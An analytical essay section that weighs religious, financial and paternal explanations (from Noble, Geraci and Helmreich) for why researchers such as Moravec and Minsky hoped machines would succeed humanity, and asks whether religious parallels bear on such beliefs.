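Several scholars have tried to explain why anyone would find machine succession attractive, and the best-known explanation is religious. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble argued that modern technology and Christianity grew up together, which according to The Frailest Thing he meant as a literal claim about history. His chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", comes between chapters on space exploration and genetic engineering.

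Tingis Magazine sympathetically summarizes his argument. Early Christian thinkers had looked down on practical work, but in the Middle Ages some monks came to see it as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Francis Bacon and others later hoped that science would restore Adam's power over nature. If the mind is the godlike part of a person and the body is the fallen part, a machine that thinks without flesh looks like a step towards salvation.

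Noble's evidence includes the way AI researchers talked about bodies. In the Tingis summary, Minsky calls the human body a "bloody mess of organic matter". According to a review on Openflows, Noble was amused that Minsky and the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener each believed they were descended from the rabbi who, in legend, brought a clay figure called the golem to life. This gives Noble's argument little support, because the golem comes from Jewish folklore, has a physical body, and in the best-known versions is a servant whose maker has to switch it off.

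Reviewers raised more general doubts. In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* found that Noble sometimes strained to fit everything into his pattern. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggested that people first became interested in technology and then justified it with their culture's beliefs, because their neighbours might otherwise have suspected them of worldliness or magic. This explanation is plausible for medieval monks but less so for Minsky, who had no need to appear religious at MIT.

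But another explanation would also fit him. Most people fear dying, and Christianity and uploading both offer an escape from death, so they may resemble each other for that reason, without one having come from the other.

Noble's theory also explains only part of the view. A wish to leave the body could explain the appeal of uploading, but not why anyone would welcome robots that were never human. The theory doesn't fit Moravec's research either, since he thought machines would become intelligent by having bodies and interacting with the physical world.

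### Geraci on apocalypse, prestige and money

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2008) listed three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel out of place in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil have all three, since they complain that human minds learn slowly and then die, look forward to a universe full of computation, and expect to enter it by uploading themselves.

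Fear of death alone could produce most of that list, so the more unusual similarities are better evidence. Geraci and Robinson point to one, a future in two stages. In some Christian prophecy, Jesus rules the Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a new world. In Moravec's future, people enjoy a long retirement before the machines take the planet apart.

Moravec's future does resemble the biblical story, but he derived each stage from his own ideas about taxes and competition. He also left out the story's central event, in which God rewards the good and defeats the wicked. In Moravec's future, slow minds get eaten whether or not they were good.

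Geraci's comparison with Japan is a better test of whether religion makes a difference. Shinto finds spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he doubted that we could ever be sure a robot was conscious. In Geraci's account, people with these traditions tend to welcome robots into society as they are, without a story about humans leaving their bodies.

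If engineers' hopes vary with the religion around them, religion probably has some influence. However, Geraci admitted that scholars had taken only tentative first steps in studying Japan. The journalist Grant Fjermedal also claimed in the 1980s that people at the major Japanese laboratories took Moravec's ideas seriously, which fits poorly with Geraci's contrast.

The other half of Geraci's explanation is practical. A summary of his 2010 book from the Social Science Research Council says that these beliefs matter to research because they promote public and private funding for robotics and AI. He gave several examples:

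- Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling the government's spending on the subject.
- A 2007 report by a congressional committee discussed the Singularity and cited Kurzweil.
- Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

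These examples show that by the 2000s someone who predicted that humans would merge with machines could win attention and money, but not that anyone adopted the belief to get them. All three involve Kurzweil, and two concern nanotechnology, which had many supporters who didn't expect to become machines. The same ideas also frightened people, as shown by the worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines in the 2003 law.

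Moravec's career doesn't fit the practical explanation well. He first brought his argument to a wide public through a science-fiction magazine, an unlikely way to seek research funding. Geraci himself wrote that robotics research in the West mostly doesn't depend on these promises. He also found that 30 percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one of the books he was studying. But he recruited them through robotics websites, and many people read books they disagree with.

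Prestige and money can explain why a belief spreads without explaining why anyone first held it. Geraci complained that other commentators had missed the "intellectual honesty" with which the writers put forward their spiritual claims.

### Helmreich on creators and fathers

Geraci named Stefan Helmreich as an exception to this complaint. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), Helmreich argued that the artificial life researchers he had lived among thought of making life as the act of a lone male creator who puts a seed of information into a passive medium. God does something similar in Genesis, and people long believed that fathers did it in reproduction.

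This theory explains the vocabulary better than the other two. Moravec and Minsky both called intelligent machines our children, Hillis wanted to build a machine that would be proud of us, and Rucker modelled the inventor of his robots on his own father. Thomas Ray called his first digital creature the ancestor. Noble noticed something similar and ended his book with an appendix on technology and gender called "A Masculine Millennium".

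A wish for machines instead of children doesn't fully explain these men's view. Hillis told Ferriss that when his company closed, he had baby twins and a daughter born that day. Alletta Belin co-wrote one of the clearest statements of the view, so it didn't appeal only to would-be fathers.

The larger difficulty with Helmreich's theory is that fathers don't usually want their children to replace everybody else. Thinking of a machine as a child might lead someone to wish it well, educate it and leave it money, but wanting it to replace humanity takes a further argument. The researchers still had to make that argument, though the theory helps explain why they found it comforting.

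All three theories also apply to too many people. Almost everyone in American AI grew up in a culture shaped by Christianity, knew that grants were useful, and was familiar with the idea of fatherhood. John McCarthy and Herbert Simon shared that background but wanted machines that would work for people. Influences that nearly everyone shared can't fully explain why a few people came to hope for machine succession. Something more personal must have mattered too, perhaps including a ten-year-old's pleasure in a robot made of tin cans.

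### Whether a religious parallel matters

Critics often treat the religious parallels as conclusive. Geraci came close in 2018, when he pointed out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asked why we should believe the latest one. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of anyone who gives a date. But he also admitted that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike most prophets, could point to measurable progress.

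A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In the 1950s, people who warned that a nuclear war could burn the world's cities in an afternoon sounded like the Book of Revelation, but the danger was real. We have to study machines to find out whether they will overtake people. Moravec's forecast about the price of computing power turned out well and his forecast about household robots didn't, and knowing that he resembled Saint Paul wouldn't have helped us predict either result.

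*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on existential risk, contrasts two views on whether transhumanism is a religious movement. Geraci considers it one because of its historical links with apocalyptic Christianity. Nick Bostrom disagrees and points to the scientific or philosophical expertise of many transhumanists. Neither argument shows whether a particular transhumanist is right, since a person can be both religious and an expert.

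If anything, the parallel with religion suggests that the roboticists were sincere, because people usually mean their religion. In a podcast interview with Hunger for Wholeness, Geraci was asked whether the roboticists knew they were doing religion, and he began by saying that he thought Moravec's wife was a pastor. At most, this suggests that Moravec had been exposed to religious teaching. But people can model their hopes on a religious tradition without noticing, and still hold them just as firmly.

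The parallel is more useful for examining the claim that succession would be good. Christians have a reason to expect a better world after the apocalypse, because they believe a good God will make it. Moravec and Minsky also expected a good outcome, but without a God to guarantee it. If their confidence came partly from a familiar story, they may have sincerely mistaken that story for an argument that succession would turn out well.
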